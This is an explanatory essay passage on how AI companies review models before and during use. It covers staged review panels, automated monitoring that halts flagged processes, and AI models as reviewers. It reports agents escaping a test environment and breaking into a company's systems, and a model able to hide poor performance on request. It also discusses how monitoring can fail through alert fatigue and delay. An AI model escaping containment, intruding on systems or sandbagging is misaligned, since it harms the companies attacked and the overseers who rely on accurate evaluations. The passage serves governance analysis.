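Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India. The joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to approve such uses had not reviewed the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024. Hagey reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

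The safety board's size and voting rule made no difference here, because nobody asked it to vote. A technical barrier would have helped more. If OpenAI's systems had blocked access to unreleased models that lacked a recorded approval, a team at Microsoft could not have skipped the review, by mistake or on purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents did serious harm without any release. During a cybersecurity test, they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic then found its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. A body that only approves releases would not have been asked about any of these tests.

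OpenAI has since moved some reviews earlier. Staff must now complete alignment tests before wider internal use of an Astra model, and the model first goes through a period of restricted use, according to the system card. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and proposes that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training, before they continue it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different controls for each stage, which in effect ask three questions:

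| Stage | Question for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Research | Can the model get out of its test environment? |
| Use inside the company | Will it behave well with real files and systems, and would staff notice if it didn't? |
| Public release | What could go wrong among millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it? |

The people who can answer the first question, mostly security engineers, may know little about the third. This is a reason to use a different small panel at each stage, as long as each panel tells the next about its doubts.

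No panel can meet fast enough to stop an attack in progress, so OpenAI also relies on automated monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it. This is a kind of any-objection rule in which an automated alert counts as the objection, and staff must justify continuing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

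The rule also takes staff time. If the company ran a million processes a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would get 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them would take 50 hours a day. Staff would probably be tempted to dismiss alerts after a glance, and wrongly dismissing a real one would defeat the safeguard. Even a careful check can come too late, because hundreds of agents can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

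### AI models as reviewers

AI models could help with the volume of reviews, but they seem to be weaker at judging proposals than at finding certain kinds of flaw. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

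Condorcet's theorem gives an optimistic estimate of how accurate a group of such models could be. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of thirteen models is right 77% of the time, the same as one human. But copies of one model would make many of the same mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't help if each model does worse than chance.

Astra can find previously unknown security holes, so it might well find more faults in a hospital's drafting software than any member of the hospital's committee. Even an AI reviewer no better than the humans in the running example would help under an any-objection rule. Adding it to a panel of four would raise the catch rate from 76% to 83% if its misses were independent of theirs, and would raise false alarms from 19% to 23%. A person could check its objections.

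A company should be more careful about asking a model to review itself or a closely related model. The two may share blind spots, and OpenAI's tests show that Astra can hide poor performance when told to. A model from a different company would be better, although models trained on similar text may still overlook similar problems.

At Meta, AI has partly replaced human reviewers. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks in new features for apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues.

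The safety of this system depends heavily on how well it sorts the requests. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new features carry a serious risk, and the system sends 100 features to human reviewers, including 40 of the risky ones. The other ten risky features are released without human review. That may still be better than asking a tired committee to look at all 1,000. But the system sorts features using only the product team's questionnaire answers, and the team may not know about a risk or may prefer not to mention it. Meta said it would audit the automated decisions. Those audits will find more if the auditors try the feature before reading the team's answers.
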